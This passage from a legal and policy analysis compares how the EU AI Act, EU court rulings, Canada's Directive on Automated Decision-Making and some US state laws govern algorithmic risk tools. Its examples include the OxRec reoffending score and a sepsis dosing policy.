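The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some simple uses of statistical regression, the method used to set OxRec's weights, so lawyers could argue about whether OxRec qualifies. If it fell outside the definition, none of the Act's duties would apply, even though faults in its code can affect a prison sentence as much as faults in a neural network can.

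Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. For example, the police could not score every resident of a city by age, income and neighbourhood to decide whom to watch. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

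The boundary is hard to draw for probation. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes law enforcement tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, and tools that assess past criminal behaviour. But a record of convictions is personal data, so a score calculated entirely from convictions, age and income is arguably based solely on profiling. A provider would probably reply that an officer makes the final assessment and considers other facts. On that argument, the officer's involvement helps make the tool lawful, even if she nearly always agrees with the score.

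Providers of some systems in Annex III can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Slovenia's regulator AKOS explains that systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. The European Commission applies the same rule to software that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence.

A tool that predicts reoffending, counts as AI and is not banned will therefore be high-risk, but no notified body will examine it. Article 43 requires "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including law enforcement and the courts. The provider checks its own quality management system, documentation and design process, and declares that the system complies.

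The exception is biometrics, where a provider of facial recognition software needs an outside assessment unless it has fully applied the official standards. If the police will use the software, a public supervisory authority carries out that assessment. An outside body may therefore check the software police use to identify a suspect, but will not check the software used to score him for sentencing.

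The provider of OxRec would probably be the Dutch probation organisations, which put the Oxford model into their own software, so they would be assessing a system they also use. Self-assessment could still have helped, because the Act requires a provider to test the system and make someone accountable for it. But a provider that didn't think to compare the code with the published model before launch might not think to do so during a self-assessment either.

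The probation service would also have to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies that use most Annex III systems. They must describe who will be affected, how those people could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. They send the result to a supervisory authority but do not need its approval. The Omnibus lets them reuse parts of the impact assessment that privacy law already requires. In the OxRec case, the privacy assessment did not mention the algorithms, so reusing it would have left them out of the new assessment too.

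### Dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The new dates differ for the two systems:

| | Sepsis policy sold as a medical device | Reoffending tool for a probation service |
|---|---|---|
| Reason it is high-risk | Device law requires an outside assessment | Annex III lists this use |
| Assessor before use | Notified body | The provider |
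| High-risk duties begin | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Same design already in use by then | Exempt, unless intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Fundamental rights assessment by the user | Not normally | Yes |

If the Dutch organisations relaunched OxRec before December 2027 and did not significantly change its design afterwards, they would have until August 2030, 12 years after officers first used it, to comply with the AI Act. A sepsis policy already on sale would still have to meet medical device law, whatever its status under the Act.

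Medical devices nearly left this system. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I. Hardly any of the Act applies to those in Section B, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the law on each product. During the negotiations, members of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. Whether they lost them would have depended on how fully the EU copied the requirements into device law. A notified body would still have assessed the sepsis policy, but perhaps without applying the AI Act's rules on training data and oversight.

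The final text moved only machinery. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, attributes this to the Council, which represents the national governments and wanted to keep parallel requirements. But a revision of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. CPME (2026), the association of European doctors, reproduces the proposed wording. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the dispute to continue over this proposal.

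Even without that revision, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not duplicate it. The Commission may limit Article 14, among other provisions.

The supply of assessors is another problem. The Omnibus lets existing device assessors check AI requirements if the authorities have already verified certain competences, but these assessors must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to one of the law's recitals, this interim power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the duties for devices begin. Team-NB, an association of these assessors, complains that almost two years had already passed with little done to set up the designation procedures.

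### Explanations and the EU court

A person who faces a decision based on a reoffending score will be able to demand an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* says the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most systems in Annex III, but not medical devices as such, so a sepsis patient could not use it.

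Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Article 86 right probably has little effect before December 2027, because the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk does not apply until then.

The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations used to argue that this restriction didn't apply to them because a person made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this defence in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from the credit agency SCHUFA, which would not disclose how it weighted the data. The court held that calculating a credit score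 can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, neither company would have owed the applicant an explanation of the score, since the agency made no loan decisions and the bank did not know the method.

The same reasoning might apply to hospitals. Doctors in the iNCDSS trial accepted 98.9 percent of the recommended insulin doses, and a patient could argue that the doctors drew strongly on the software. A hospital could reply that each doctor examined the patient and could have changed the dose. The ruling concerned credit and did not set a rate of agreement above which human review stops counting.

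In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court described what an adequate explanation contains. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, which of her data were used in the assessment and how. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but showing how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the developer claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see.

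A provider could produce such an explanation even for a deep RL policy by changing a patient's blood pressure in the software and recording the new dose. The patient would learn what affects the dose, but not whether the effect is correct.

Defendants have less protection than phone customers in this respect. A separate law, Directive 2016/680, applies when police, prosecutors and criminal courts process data about offences and punishments. It also prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects, unless the law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. But its right of access does not expressly include the logic behind a decision, and data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. A defendant could argue that *SCHUFA* should apply here too, or rely on the right to a fair trial.

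The Court of Justice has been stricter about systems that keep learning. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it interpreted an EU law under which police screen air passengers against "pre-determined criteria". The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It added that opacity could make it impossible to find out why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. The ruling covers only passenger screening, but a reinforcement learning system that updated itself while in police use would be open to the same objection.

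### Canada's directive

Canada requires outside experts to review some of the systems its federal government uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any "system, tool, or statistical model" that makes an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. A fixed formula like OxRec's would clearly meet this definition. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also applies when software only assists an officer who makes the final decision.

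Before launching a system, a department answers a questionnaire about its design, data and likely effects. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. Under the 2023 text, these have the following consequences:

| Level | Likely impact | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief | None | May be automated | No special approval |
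| II | Moderate, short-term | At least one expert | May be automated | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A human decision and an expert review are thus separate requirements, and a department cannot use one to avoid the other. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, carrying out the safeguards required at an impact level does not lower that level. Under American device law, by contrast, software can avoid FDA review partly because a doctor can check it.

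The experts may come from universities, research organisations, specialised companies or, within limits, other parts of government. The department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes live. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. A Wisconsin court with a similar right could have had COMPAS examined despite its developer's trade secrets.

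The review has weaknesses as an outside check. Departments choose their own reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the directive does not give the reviewers a veto. Instead of using expert reviewers, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The developers of the AI Clinician and OxRec had both published in journals, but the journal reviewers did not prevent the problem with the time blocks, and they could not have found coding faults in software that the Dutch organisations built later.

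The directive binds only federal departments, while the provinces run hospitals and most courts and employ or oversee most police. It covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal prison service had broken its duty to keep accurate information about prisoners. Despite long-standing concerns, the service had kept using risk and psychological tools on Indigenous prisoners without investigating whether the tools worked for them. The directive would not cover those tools because they predate the cutoff, but the service would have to complete the questionnaire for an equivalent new tool.

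The 24 June 2025 amendments to Canada's directive increased transparency, strengthened testing and made senior officials more accountable, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*.

### Laws that require a human decision-maker

Some American states have a simpler rule. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on that ground. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely only on group data. State regulators may inspect the software, but the law does not require an independent review before an insurer uses it.

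A 2025 Virginia law requires the responsible official to make decisions about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, and it prohibits making any of them without human involvement. Defendants can challenge the use of an AI recommendation by any means the law already allows.

Judge Horne's sentence in *Loomis* and every Dutch probation report with a wrong OxRec percentage would have complied with the Virginia rule. A defendant who cannot know that a recommendation is wrong gains little from the right to challenge it. Green makes a similar objection, that such rules can make a poor tool look safe.

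A human can also make a decision with almost no review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. Regulators could enforce California's law in such a case, because a doctor cannot consider a patient's history in about a second. But they would need the insurer's records of review times to prove a violation, since each rejection would carry a doctor's name and look proper on its own.

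These laws do solve the problem of accountability by identifying a person who must answer for the decision, so an insurer or a court cannot say that the computer decided. They are also inexpensive and took effect quickly, while the EU's high-risk duties are still more than a year away.

### The dispute over self-assessment

The EU's lawmakers limited outside assessment of systems like reoffending scores "at least in an initial phase". They explained in the AI Act's recitals that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, whereas these systems pose a different kind of risk. The shortage of assessors for medical devices supports this caution. A compulsory review by people who do not understand probation could delay a useful tool and still miss its faults. The provider also knows the system best, and can face fines if it breaks the rules.

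An outside assessor does not guarantee safety either. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body was auditing its quality system. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient.

The argument against self-assessment is strongest in criminal justice. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* justifies the high-risk label by the imbalance of power between authorities and individuals, and by the risk of arrest or loss of liberty. A hospital can refuse to buy a dosing policy and a patient can sometimes refuse the dose, but a defendant can't choose another probation service. Defendants therefore have little influence over the organisation that assesses the tool, even though they have the most to lose.

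Self-assessment also leaves the provider's assumptions unchallenged. The Dutch organisations, which believed that neighbourhood and income were legitimate predictors, could have filled in every document honestly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

The Act provides some outside checks after launch. Supervisory authorities can demand a provider's documentation, test the system and, as a last resort, obtain its source code. Under the Omnibus, equality and human rights bodies can get documents through these authorities when their work requires it. The Commission may also extend notified-body assessment to the rest of Annex III, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough assessors. If an authority never inspected reoffending tools, the Commission would get little evidence from it that self-assessment was failing, even if many of the tools were faulty.

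The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of compliance with them. Evidence of compliance with Canada's directive is mostly indirect. In a consultation for the directive's third review, participants asked the Government of Canada for a public register of systems, stronger oversight, better impact assessments and a study of whether the existing requirements were effective.

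Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated tools to select staff to commission an independent audit for bias and publish the results. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits for 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. European providers will at first have similar freedom to decide whether a statistical risk score is an AI system.
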